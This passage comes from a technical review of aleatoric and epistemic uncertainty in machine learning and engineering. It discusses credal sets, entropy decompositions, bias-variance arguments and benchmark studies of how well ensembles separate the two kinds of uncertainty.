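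In 1961 the statistician Howard Raiffa used coin tosses to argue against Ellsberg's three-colour example. In the simpler two-urn case, a player who chooses a colour by tossing a coin has exactly a 0.5 chance of winning from either urn, whatever the second one contains. If the player can remove the ambiguity for free, it is hard to see why the second urn should be worth less. Ellsberg replied that adding a coin changes the choice people face.

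Another objection is that the credal set can be arbitrary. Suppose 99 networks in an ensemble give class 1 a probability of 0.95 and one gives it 0.2. Predicting class 1 has an average loss of 0.06 but a worst case of 0.8, so the worst-case rule leads to declining because of a single network. Training more networks can raise that worst case but not lower it. Dropping outliers would help, but then someone has to decide which networks count as outliers. An analyst who can't justify a probability of 0.5 may find it just as hard to justify 0.01 and 0.99 as exact limits.

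Finally, Bayesians can express caution through the loss function. Giving a missed disease a higher loss makes a doctor more careful, but equally careful for A and B. The doctor will treat them differently only if the loss depends on many outcomes together. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same scan and one ensemble member has the right probability for all of them. Predicting class 1 for everyone leads to about 500 errors for scan A, and to either about 10 or about 990 for scan B. A hospital that especially fears a disastrous total could square the average loss per patient. Predicting then has an expected loss of 0.25 for A and 0.49 for B, compared with 0.36 for declining. The hospital should therefore predict for A and decline for B, a decision it can reach using ordinary expected loss and a joint predictive distribution.

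### What the seismic committee asked for

Engineers have argued over the same choice for buildings and power plants. The US Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee set out a method whose main result is a hazard curve, which gives the probability that shaking at a site will exceed each level. The committee wanted analysts to keep aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separate throughout, and to show users the full range of curves that the epistemic part allows.

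The National Academies panel that compared the two earthquake models described earlier also reviewed this method, and observed that handling uncertainty could take most of the effort in a study. The committee had given several reasons for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, including clearer communication and discipline for the analyst. It had also noted that engineers sometimes prefer the median hazard to the mean because the median is more stable.

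Suppose three equally credible models estimate the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1, 2 and 30 in 10,000. The median is 2 and the mean is 11. If the third estimate doubles, the median stays at 2 and the mean rises to 21. An owner who wants to minimise expected loss should care about that change, so the median's stability is a weakness for that owner. The panel found no clear rationale for the preference in the committee's report.

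The panel thought how much detail was needed depended on the stage of the work. Experts comparing models need to see every source of uncertainty. A few tests of how sensitive the hazard is to each assumption may be enough to plan further research. For a final decision that must allow for later shifts in the mean hazard, the panel suggested showing each expert's mean estimate. If the three models above belonged to three experts, the owner would see 1, 2 and 30, and could ask whether the design would still be acceptable if the third expert were right. Nobody would have to label any uncertainty as aleatory or epistemic. The panel admitted this was an imperfect substitute, because future evidence might not support any of the present experts.

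### How a failure probability becomes a range

Li and colleagues show how much the choice of method can matter with their example of a structure that has a 0.27% failure probability. The structure fails if the load exceeds its strength. For the p-boxes, they let the mean strength vary from 45 to 55 instead of fixing it at 50, and the mean load from 18 to 22 instead of fixing it at 20. They also let the standard deviations vary within ranges.

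| Method | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 0.27% |
| P-box, distributions of any shape | 0.004% to 2.97% |
| P-box, normal distributions only | 0.005% to 2.76% |
| Fuzzy probability | 0.27%, widening to 0.005% to 2.75% |
| Distribution over the parameters | average 2.2%; 95% interval from almost 0 to 16% |

For normal distributions, the failure probability is highest when mean strength is lowest and mean load and the standard deviations are highest. The exact maximum is 2.85%, but the researchers searched by random sampling and found a slightly lower value. The fuzzy method grades parameter values from 0 to 1 by how possible they are. At grade 1 only the fixed values remain, and the range widens as the analyst includes lower grades.

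The last row isn't directly comparable with the p-boxes because it assumes much more uncertainty about the parameters, with a 95% range for the mean strength of roughly 33 to 72. But it shows that averaging doesn't ignore epistemic uncertainty. The average is about eight times the fixed-parameter figure of 0.27%, because weak structures and heavy loads raise the failure probability by more than strong structures and light loads lower it. The fixed-parameter figure is too low because it leaves out parameter uncertainty. Li and colleagues mainly recommend avoiding fixed-parameter calculations when epistemic uncertainty is present, and a Bayesian would agree.

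The average and the worst case can still lead to different decisions. If every parameter value in the p-box ranges were equally likely, the average failure probability would be about 0.4%. Under a legal limit of 1%, the structure would pass if judged by the average but fail if judged by the upper bound of 2.8%. Li and colleagues say that the upper bound is the main concern in most engineering applications, but that relying on it alone to design a new structure can be too conservative.

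They also updated the last version with five measurements each of strength and load. The standard deviation of the failure probability, divided by its average, fell from 2.17 to 0.81, which they describe as a 63% reduction in relative epistemic uncertainty. But the measured strengths averaged only 43.6 and the loads 31, so the structure now looked much more dangerous. The 95% interval moved to 0.4–24%, wider in percentage points than before. In a second example, a building foundation, their measure of epistemic uncertainty fell by about half after five soil samples, while the 95% interval rose from 0.7–16% to 11–55%. A regulator who looked only at the fall in epistemic uncertainty would miss the most important result, which is that failure now looked more likely in both examples.

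### What a regulator gains from seeing the range

A range shows whether a decision is robust. With a legal limit of 5%, the structure in the first example passes for every distribution in either p-box, so the regulator can approve it without deciding which parameter values are most likely. With a limit of 1%, approval depends on that judgement, and the average of 0.4% doesn't show this.

Showing the range also makes it easier to hold people accountable. A company that wants approval could choose weights that bring the average just below the limit. A regulator who sees the failure probability for each set of assumptions can question that choice. But the company could also choose ranges that are too narrow, so the regulator has to check those too.

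The range can help engineers decide where to spend money on data. If only the mean strength varies, the failure probability runs from 0.06% to 1.0%. If only the mean load varies, it runs from 0.15% to 0.47%. Testing the material therefore looks more useful than measuring the load, if both cost the same. But a wide range doesn't always make data valuable. If the limit is 5%, a test result could change the decision only if it put a parameter outside its assumed range.

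A regulator can get all of these benefits without a worst-case rule. They can look at the range to see which assumptions matter and then decide by the average.

### Evidence from deep learning

Manchingal and colleagues support their proposal with benchmark results. On CIFAR-10, four methods based on intervals, credal sets or random sets were generally better at recognising unfamiliar images than ensembles, approximate Bayesian networks and an ordinary network. They also had high accuracy and low calibration error. On one photograph from an unusually difficult set, an ordinary network assigned 95% confidence to a wrong label, while a random-set network assigned only 33% to its own wrong label.

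These results could matter in practice, but they don't show that a cautious decision-maker needs sets of probabilities. Calibration error compares accuracy with a single confidence value, so that part of the test measures the quality of a single distribution derived from the set. An ordinary network with better calibrated probabilities would also have been less confident in the wrong label. The methods also differ in how they train their networks, so it is hard to tell whether the sets caused the gains.

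The benchmarks don't measure the loss from any decision either. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that making decisions with sets can take a lot of computation, and that researchers have no accepted overall measure for comparing set predictions with ordinary ones. A direct test would make decisions from the same trained networks using a worst-case rule and using their average, then compare the typical and most severe losses. Credal Wrapper, one of the four methods, would suit this test because it builds its credal sets from an existing ensemble's predictions.

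## Do the standard formulas measure what they are named for?

Epistemic scores and credal sets both start from the spread among an ensemble's forecasts. A score can be misleading because its formula summarises the spread badly, or because the spread leaves out much of the epistemic uncertainty.

### Two models left, or infinitely many

The learner that Kirchhof and colleagues described has only two models left, one certain of class 1 and the other certain of class 0. A second learner, for comparison, has seen no data and considers every probability of class 1 from 0 to 1 equally likely.

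| Probabilities of class 1 still possible | Models left | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | Infinitely many | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Only 0.5 (input A) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Mutual information assigns the maximum epistemic uncertainty to the learner with two models, and about a quarter as much to the learner with no data. Counting the remaining models gives the opposite order. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that the opposite order is right, because a learner who knows that the outcome is fixed in advance "undoubtedly knows more than nothing". It concludes that mutual information measures conflict between models more than it measures ignorance.

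Mutual information still measures something definite, which for a Bayesian model is the expected regret under logarithmic loss, as Paplhám and colleagues note. The learner with two models would reduce its expected loss by a full bit if it found out which is right. The learner with no data expects a reduction of only 0.28 bits, because the truth may well turn out to be noisy. The number of remaining models is a better guide to how much work it would take to find out. The learner with two models needs only one label. If the true probability is 0.5, the other learner's estimate will still have a standard deviation of about 0.05 after 100 labels. Someone deciding whether to refer a case to an expert needs to know the expected reduction in loss, while someone planning a labelling budget also needs to know how many labels it will take.

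### The axioms of Wimmer and colleagues

Wimmer and colleagues list six properties that they think measures of uncertainty should have.

| Property | Entropy decomposition |
|---|---|
| No term is negative | Holds |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero if the learner is sure of the probabilities | Holds |
| Total and epistemic uncertainty are highest if all probabilities are equally likely | Fails for epistemic |
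| Spreading belief out around the same average raises total and epistemic uncertainty | Fails for total |
| Moving belief towards even odds doesn't lower total or aleatoric uncertainty | Not disputed |
| Moving belief without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty the same | Fails |

The objection to total uncertainty is that it depends only on the averaged forecast, so all three learners in the first table have the same total. A total should behave this way for a single decision judged by expected loss. The axiom makes sense for someone who wants uncertainty from ignorance to count for more than uncertainty from chance, so accepting it means taking a side in the dispute over Ellsberg's urns.

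The last property fails because mutual information depends on where the forecasts lie. Two members that assign probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to class 1 give an epistemic uncertainty of 0.03 bits, while two that assign 0.79 and 0.99 give 0.09 bits, although both pairs differ by 0.2. This is reasonable under logarithmic loss, which penalizes the same forecast error more near certainty, but it may not be under a different loss.

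Wimmer and colleagues also object, mistakenly, that mutual information can fail to rise when belief spreads out around the same average. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so spreading the members out lowers their average entropy. The total entropy stays the same, so mutual information, which is the total minus the average, rises. In their example, the average forecast changes from 0.7 to 0.5, and mutual information still rises, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

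Their most general objection is to adding the two parts together. Suppose a learner is about to watch a new coin, which happens to be fair. The true aleatoric uncertainty of each toss is 1 bit, which is also the maximum for the total. Subtracting one from the other leaves no epistemic uncertainty, even though the learner has not seen any tosses. Wimmer and colleagues instead argue that if total and epistemic uncertainty both start at their maximum on the same scale, the aleatoric part has to start at zero, even though the coin is noisy. They infer that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true noise.

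The entropy decomposition avoids the contradiction because its aleatoric term is only the learner's current estimate of the noise, which is 0.72 bits for the learner with no data. Both terms are averages over the same beliefs, so they always sum to the total entropy.

In experiments, the aleatoric estimate often changed when it should have stayed the same. Wimmer and colleagues tested ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of one trained network. As they increased the training data from 1% to 100% of two standard image sets, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of four cases, although the noise in the images was the same throughout. In another test, the models learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then had to classify shapes that were almost square. For the same images, most of the extra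 uncertainty counted as aleatoric under the ensemble but as epistemic under the Laplace approximation, so the label depended on the method.

### Seven quantities with two names

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use the same word for different quantities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* finds four quantities called "aleatoric" and three called "epistemic" in Gal's thesis and the two 2017 papers that popularized the distinction.

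The standard formulas can give values far from the quantities they are named for. In an invented example, every patient with a certain scan has a tumour. The training labels come from a doctor who misses one tumour in five, and the test labels come from biopsies, which are always right. The model is an ensemble of two simple classifiers trained on little data. They give this scan the same forecasts as input B, 0.99 and 0.01. With unlimited data, both would settle on 0.6, because they are too simple to fit this scan better without getting others wrong.

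| Name | Quantity | Value (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the model's prediction after unlimited data | 0.97 |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the training labels | 0.72 |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the test labels | 0 |
| Aleatoric | Average entropy of the members now | 0.08 |
| Epistemic | Fall in the prediction's entropy after unlimited data | 0.03 |
| Epistemic | Entropy over the models | 1 |
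| Epistemic | Mutual information between outcome and model | 0.92 |

The four aleatoric values would agree if the model were flexible enough, had unlimited data, and trained on labels from the same source as the test labels. Published methods usually output the average entropy of the members and the mutual information. A hospital that interpreted 0.92 bits as the benefit of more training data would greatly overestimate that benefit, since more data of the same kind would remove only 0.03 bits.

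The entropy over the models is the least useful of the seven for a neural network, because many different sets of weights make identical predictions. For example, the 100 units of a hidden layer can be reordered without changing any prediction, and the choice among the orderings alone has an entropy of about 525 bits. A 2026 paper by David Rügamer of the Munich research centre MCML shows that a lot of uncertainty about the weights can remain even when the data have determined the function that the network computes.

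### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

A Bayesian can answer many of these objections by saying exactly which expectation each term represents. That answer is only as good as the second-order distribution, and Jiménez and colleagues argue that current methods leave most of the epistemic uncertainty out of it. They distinguish five sources, which might look like this for a company that predicts delivery times:

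| Source | Example | Does an ordinary ensemble register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Even the best network of the chosen kind can't represent the effect of traffic | No |
| Estimation bias | Regularisation pulls every network towards the average delivery time | No |
| Data uncertainty | A different sample of past deliveries would have given a different network | No |
| Procedural uncertainty | Different random starting weights would have given a different network | Yes |
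| Distributional uncertainty | The city has changed its road layout since training | Only if the members happen to disagree |

Approximation error and estimation bias together make up model bias. For squared error, the classical bias-variance decomposition shows where it belongs. Let $f$ be the true average delivery time for an address, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, $\hat f$ the prediction of a trained network, and $\bar f$ the average prediction over many retrainings, each with a new data set and a new random seed. Then

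$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big]=\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(f-\bar f)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

If the true average is 30 minutes, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the retrained networks' predictions average 26 with a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared error is 9 (noise) + 16 (squared bias) + 1 (variance) = 26. Jiménez and colleagues use a version of this identity that covers any strictly proper scoring rule. They count only the noise as aleatoric, so epistemic uncertainty includes both the bias and the variance.

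The usual epistemic estimate can cover only the variance, because measuring the bias would require knowing $f$. Regularisation makes this omission worse, because it generally lowers variance and raises bias. A network regularised so strongly that it predicts the same delivery time for every address would hardly change between retrainings, so its epistemic estimate would be close to zero. Gruber and colleagues add that the trade-off between bias and variance comes from models with fewer parameters than data points. Very large networks can behave differently, and researchers don't yet understand what this means for uncertainty.

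Standard ensembles also miss part of the variance. Because the members share one data set, their disagreement measures only procedural uncertainty.

### How bias turns into noise

The missing bias doesn't simply disappear. Networks that predict a mean $\hat f$ and a variance $v$ usually train on the loss that Kendall and Gal used. For a fixed $\hat f$, the average loss is lowest when $v$ equals the average squared error. The outcome $y$ is $f$ plus noise, so the best variance is

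$$v=(f-\hat f)^2+\sigma^2.$$

The learned "noise" therefore contains the squared error of the fitted mean as well as the real noise. (Jiménez and colleagues give this formula in an appendix. Their main text has $y$ in place of $f$, which would count the noise twice.)

Suppose every member of an ensemble predicts 26 minutes for an address where the true average is 30 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. Each member learns a variance of 25, which is the squared bias (16) plus the noise variance (9). Because the members agree, the ensemble reports an aleatoric variance of 25 and an epistemic variance of zero, when the correct figures are 9 and 16.

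The total can still be useful. A 90% interval based on the learned variance runs from about 18 to 34 minutes and contains the actual time for 92% of deliveries. If the ensemble had learned the true noise but kept its wrong mean, the interval would run from 21 to 31 minutes and contain only 62%. A dispatcher who has to promise a delivery window is therefore better off with the learned variance. But a manager who took the label "aleatoric" literally would conclude that a better model couldn't help, although a perfect one would narrow the interval by 40%.

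This protection depends on the bias showing up in the training errors. If a network fits its training examples much more closely than new ones, the learned variance will be too small, and the total will be wrong too.

### The sine curve and the taxis

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the problem on artificial data from the curve

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\text{noise},$$

where the noise has a standard deviation of $x^2$. Between 0 and 0.4 the curve goes through more than seven full waves with almost no noise. Further right it is smooth, and the noise grows.

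An ensemble of ten networks failed to learn the waves on the left. Its aleatoric estimate counted the resulting errors as noise, so it was far too high there. The networks all failed in similar ways, so the epistemic estimate was low where the ensemble had the most left to learn. Raising the number of training examples from 50 to 500 lowered the epistemic estimate further but did not correct the inflated aleatoric estimate on the left.

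To measure how much the predictions really varied, the researchers drew 20 data sets and trained ten networks on each. With 100 examples per data set, the variance across all these networks averaged 0.041. The ensemble's epistemic estimate was 0.007, about a sixth of that. The ensemble's bias averaged 0.147, which corresponds to a squared bias of at least 0.022. No ensemble's estimate can include this squared bias, which was at least about three times the epistemic estimate here. Giving each member its own random resample of the data didn't help.

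They repeated the comparison on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, divided into 100 separate data sets with five networks for each. The numbers are variances of the logarithm of trip duration.

| Quantity | Average variance |
|---|---|
| Ensemble's epistemic estimate | 0.0083 |
| Variance from random seeds alone | 0.0096 |
| Variance from seeds and data together | 0.0129 |
| Ensemble's aleatoric estimate | 0.1222 |
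| Aleatoric estimate from 100 times as much data | 0.1218 |

The ensemble missed about a third of the variance, mostly the part that comes from the choice of data. But noise dominated this task, so adding the missing part would have raised the total by less than 4%. The aleatoric estimate was almost the same as the one from the full data set. This suggests extra data would have removed little bias on average, although the two estimates differed more where the model was less accurate. The comparison can't detect any bias that remained with the full data set.

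Jiménez and colleagues advise users to check for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. Treating them as lower bounds isn't safe for every method. On the sine curve with 100 examples, the Laplace approximation gave an epistemic variance of 4.2, about a hundred times the variance the researchers measured.

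### Disagreement that depends on the training procedure

Young shows that disagreement among an ensemble's members can vanish while the epistemic uncertainty stays large. In the earlier example, a child's scan meant a relapse probability of either 0.99 or 0.01, depending on an unknown fact about the disease. Suppose each member trains on thousands of simulated diseases, half of each type, but can't tell from the adult records which type it has. A forecast of 0.5 gives the lowest average loss, so every well-trained member learns to give that forecast. The members then agree, and the ensemble reports input B as if it were input A.

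In Young's test of this effect, the two possible probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9, and the true mutual information was 0.53 bits throughout. As the networks' forecasts improved, they disagreed less, and the estimate from ensembles of eight fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end. As with the biased delivery times, the total uncertainty was correct, but the formula labeled almost all of it aleatoric when 0.53 bits were epistemic.

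The opposite can happen when many solutions fit the training data equally well. Young analyses ensembles of linear models with more parameters than examples, where each member ends up at the solution nearest to its random starting weights. Doubling those starting weights quadruples the epistemic variance away from the data, even though the training data are the same. Ordinary ensembles lie between these two cases.

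For evidential networks, the width of the output curve depends on a different setting, the loss function. Suppose half the patients with a given scan are ill. If the loss is the average logarithmic loss over the curve, an even spread from 0 to 1 has a loss of 1.44 bits, a moderate peak around 0.5 has about 1.04, and an infinitely sharp peak at 0.5 has 1. Training therefore pushes the network towards complete confidence in the value 0.5, however few patients there are. If the loss uses only the curve's mean, all three curves have a loss of exactly 1 bit, so the data don't determine the curve's width.

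In practice, a regularisation term stops the curve from becoming infinitely sharp. One common kind is the curve's divergence from an even spread, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. If this term is added to the average loss per example, the best curve for the scan has a standard deviation of 0.14 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 0.05 when $\lambda$ is 0.01. The number of patients doesn't enter the calculation, so the engineer's choice of $\lambda$ determines the reported ignorance.

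*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Juergens et al., 2024) examines such problems for classification, regression and counts, and concludes that the resulting epistemic measures are relative rather than absolute. A relative score can still rank cases usefully, which is consistent with the evidential network coming first at ranking its own regret on CIFAR-10H. On the sine curve, though, even its noise estimates were poor, with an average error of 0.97 at 500 examples, compared with 0.12 for the ensemble.

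### Epistemic estimates that shrink as networks grow

The size of the network also affects the estimate. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained ensembles of simple networks on handwritten digits from MNIST and made the networks up to 128 times as wide, using photographs of clothing from FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar images.

| | Original width | 128 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
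| Accuracy on digits | 97.97% | 98.50% |
| Average mutual information, digits | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Average mutual information, clothing | 0.228 | 0.110 |
| Pairs in which the clothing has the higher mutual information | 82.4% | 84.8% |

The wider networks had learned no more about clothing than the narrow ones, but their measured epistemic uncertainty was half as large. Kirsch proposes that this happens because a wide network acts like an ensemble, which makes an ensemble of wide networks an ensemble of ensembles. Suppose individual networks give input B a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 with equal chance. The variance among single networks is 0.24. If each member of a larger ensemble is itself the average of ten such networks, the variance among the members is only 0.024. The averaged forecast is still close to 0.5, so the uncertainty removed from the epistemic part is added to the aleatoric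 part.

This is mathematically certain for explicit ensembles of ensembles, and Kirsch confirmed it by grouping 24 image classifiers in different ways. For single wide networks it remains a hypothesis, although Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large models into smaller ones. Wider networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits, so the ranking was preserved even though the absolute values collapsed. An engineer who reused a small model's alarm threshold on a large model could therefore miss many unfamiliar inputs.

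### Deriving the measure from the loss

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) respond to the complaints about the formulas by deriving measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from the user's loss function. They split the expected loss as in the doctor's decision. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy decomposition, while other losses give other measures.

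| Members' probabilities of class 1 | Epistemic, logarithmic loss (bits) | Epistemic, Brier score | Epistemic, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (input A) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 (input B) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 and 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 |

The Brier score here sums the squared errors for both classes. The order of the last two rows depends on the loss, because the members in the last row disagree about the probability but not about the class. Under the Brier score the two rows are tied, so with two classes this measure has the property that Wimmer and colleagues found missing in mutual information. Whether an axiom is reasonable therefore depends partly on the loss.

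Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier tested the idea on a data set of forest types, using an ensemble of decision trees that was allowed to decline to predict. For each of the three losses, the total uncertainty derived from that loss was the best measure for choosing which cases to discard. The choice of measure mattered most when the loss was the number of errors. With only two classes, it can't matter for this task, because all three measures rank the cases identically.

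Their theory gives less guidance on other tasks. Detecting unfamiliar images, for example, has no obvious prediction loss from which to derive a measure. As in the results described earlier, mutual information worked best for detecting such images, and the error-rate version worked best for choosing which examples to label. They conclude that no measure is best for every task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) extends the approach to numerical outcomes, using squared error and several scores for whole distributions.

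Choosing a loss to suit the decision addresses the objection that mutual information measures the wrong thing for that decision, but it can't supply information that the ensemble lacks. If every network predicts 26 minutes with the same variance, the epistemic uncertainty is zero under every loss, even though the true average is 30. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier take the second-order distribution as given and leave its training to future work.

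## How far apart are the two estimates in trained networks?

If a network's aleatoric and epistemic estimates put a set of images in the same order, no rule for ranking images can gain from using both. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) compared several methods and found that the two estimates interact in ways that partly violate their definitions. Flipout, which adds random noise to a network's weights, assigned almost all of its uncertainty to the aleatoric part. Ensembles separated the two estimates best.

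### The ImageNet benchmark

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran a much larger study in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 methods and tested all of them on CIFAR-10 and all but one on ImageNet. The entropy decomposition needs a second-order distribution, which twelve of the methods produce. For those twelve, they decomposed the prediction for every test image and calculated the rank correlation between the two estimates. This correlation is 1 if both estimates put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

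On ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. A different decomposition, which generalises the bias-variance identity, gave similar results.

Part of the reason is probably arithmetic. Suppose two ensemble members classify inputs into two classes, and their log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) for class 1 always differ by 2.

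| Members' log-odds | Members' probabilities | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.95 and 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The gap in log-odds is the same in every row, but both estimates shrink as the members become more confident, so the two estimates have a rank correlation of exactly 1. Inputs like A and B can occur only if the members' disagreement varies a lot from one input to the next for reasons unrelated to their confidence.

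Mucsányi and colleagues also tried each estimate on the other's task. They took the entropy of the labels that several people gave an ImageNet image as its true aleatoric uncertainty. They tested epistemic uncertainty by checking whether an estimate was higher for artificially corrupted images than for clean ones. The aleatoric estimates were almost always better than the epistemic ones at detecting corrupted images, and the epistemic estimates did notably well at predicting where people disagreed.

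The corruption test is weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty, because even a perfect epistemic score need not be the best detector of unfamiliar inputs. But it does show that an engineer can't use a score's name to choose it for a task. The high correlations are a more serious finding because they don't depend on the choice of task.

### How much correlation is unavoidable?

A high correlation doesn't prove that the estimates are wrong. Suppose blurred scans are harder to diagnose than sharp ones and also rarer in a hospital's archive. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would then both be higher on the blurred scans, so two perfect estimates would be correlated, and if the estimates were uncorrelated, at least one would be wrong.

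Ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, so some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable. To measure how much, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced each method's aleatoric estimate with the entropy of human labels and kept its epistemic estimate. The highest correlation between the two was 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. The 0.39 came from SWAG, whose own aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a correlation above 0.99.

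These figures are rough because people's disagreement about an image is a noisy measure of its ambiguity, and the epistemic estimates also contain errors. Random errors lower a correlation, so the true correlation between noise and ignorance may be higher than 0.45, but it would have to be much higher to explain the correlation of 0.99.

Mucsányi and colleagues made some inputs less familiar by corrupting images, which should have made the two estimates less correlated if they worked as intended. The correlations fell only slightly on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the correlation rose for the method whose estimates had been the least correlated.

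One pair of scores had a correlation of only 0.15. The aleatoric score was the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction. The epistemic score came from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those typical of each class. The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to people's disagreement, and it was the best at detecting corrupted images.

However, the Mahalanobis detector had trained on examples with the same type and strength of corruption, and its lead vanished when the researchers made the corruption one step stronger. DDU, which also relies on the density of internal features but needs no such examples, was the worst method at this task, although it had done well on very different images in the tests by Paplhám and colleagues. Engineers can therefore get two nearly unrelated numbers by measuring different things, but whether the second number is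 useful depends on the kind of unfamiliar input they expect.

### Changing one source at a time

A more direct test is to vary one source of uncertainty and see which estimate changes. Mucsányi and colleagues mention a follow-up to their benchmark that does this by changing the amount of training data.

The full test has two parts. In the first, researchers train the same kind of network on smaller and smaller shares of the data. The network makes more errors, so its epistemic estimate should rise, while its aleatoric estimate should stay the same. In the second, they shuffle a growing share of the training labels, which should raise the aleatoric estimate and leave the epistemic one unchanged.

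The disentanglement error combines the results into one number. Let $r$ be the correlation between an estimate's average over the test set and the network's error rate, with a subscript for the estimate (aleatoric or epistemic) and a superscript for what the researchers changed. The error is

$$\tfrac14\Big(\big|r_a^{\text{labels}}-1\big|+\big|r_e^{\text{data}}-1\big|+\big|r_a^{\text{data}}\big|+\big|r_e^{\text{labels}}\big|\Big).$$

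A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. A method that reported total uncertainty for both estimates could score 0.5, because each estimate would track its own source perfectly but track the other source just as well. Tests that only check whether an estimate responds to its own source would not detect this failure.

The ImageNet test used an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch. With the entropy decomposition, the ensemble's error on the test was 0.25. The epistemic estimate behaved almost ideally, with a correlation of 0.97 when the amount of data changed and about 0.02 when the labels changed. Nearly all of the 0.25 error came from the aleatoric estimate, whose correlation with the error rate had a magnitude of about 0.95 when only the amount of data changed.

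On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained from scratch had an error of 0.33. Its aleatoric estimate fell as the training set shrank, probably because networks trained on few images become overconfident, which lowers each member's entropy. When every member was instead fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, the members barely disagreed and the error rose to 0.55, slightly worse than reporting total uncertainty for both estimates.

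The choice of formula also affected the errors. Across four smaller datasets, the entropy decomposition had average errors of 0.36 to 0.46, depending on the type of network. Kendall and Gal's approach, which learns how much noise to add to the class scores, had average errors of 0.51 to 0.73.

Pretraining might therefore explain part of the high correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues found on ImageNet, where they started from pretrained networks. It can't explain the even higher correlation they found on CIFAR-10, where they trained the networks from scratch.

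The two sets of results are compatible because the disentanglement error uses averages over a whole test set. Suppose an ensemble's epistemic estimate is a tenth of its aleatoric estimate on every image. Suppose also that halving the training data doubles only the epistemic estimates, and shuffling labels doubles only the aleatoric ones. The ensemble would have a disentanglement error near 0, yet its two estimates would always rank the images the same way. An engineer could use them to judge whether the whole dataset is too small, but they wouldn't help a doctor judge whether one scan's uncertainty is more epistemic than another's.

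The error also ignores the size of a change, so an aleatoric estimate that rises steadily by 1% as data shrink gets the same penalty as one that doubles. The ImageNet result comes from a single run with only four amounts of data and four levels of label noise.

### Comparing estimates with a known truth

To test estimates input by input, researchers need to know the true uncertainty for each input. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, created tasks where this uncertainty is known.

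They start from what an ideal analyst would believe after seeing the training data. Let $F$ be a function drawn from those the analyst still considers plausible, $\sigma_F^2$ the noise that goes with it, and $\hat f$ the trained model's prediction. The posterior risk is the model's expected loss over all these functions. For squared error it is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_F\big[\sigma_F^2(x)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_F\big(F(x)\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_F[F(x)]-\hat f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

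Suppose the ideal analyst estimates that deliveries to an address take 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 for the uncertainty in that average and 3 for the variation among individual deliveries. A network predicts 26 minutes. The aleatoric part of its posterior risk is 9. The epistemic part is 20, of which 4 comes from the analyst's own uncertainty and 16 from the gap between the network's prediction and the analyst's estimate. The total posterior risk is 29.

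Other definitions leave out one of these terms. A definition based only on the spread of plausible functions would give an epistemic uncertainty of 4, which doesn't account for the network's poor prediction. A definition based on the distance from the true average would give 0 if that average happened to be 26, although nobody could have known this from the data.

Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated new outcomes from random functions. They used three families of functions, four patterns of noise and two patterns of data coverage, which gave 312 tasks. Because they knew how they had generated the outcomes, they could calculate the ideal analyst's beliefs. They then ran 17 methods ten times on each task and ranked the inputs by each estimate and by the truth.

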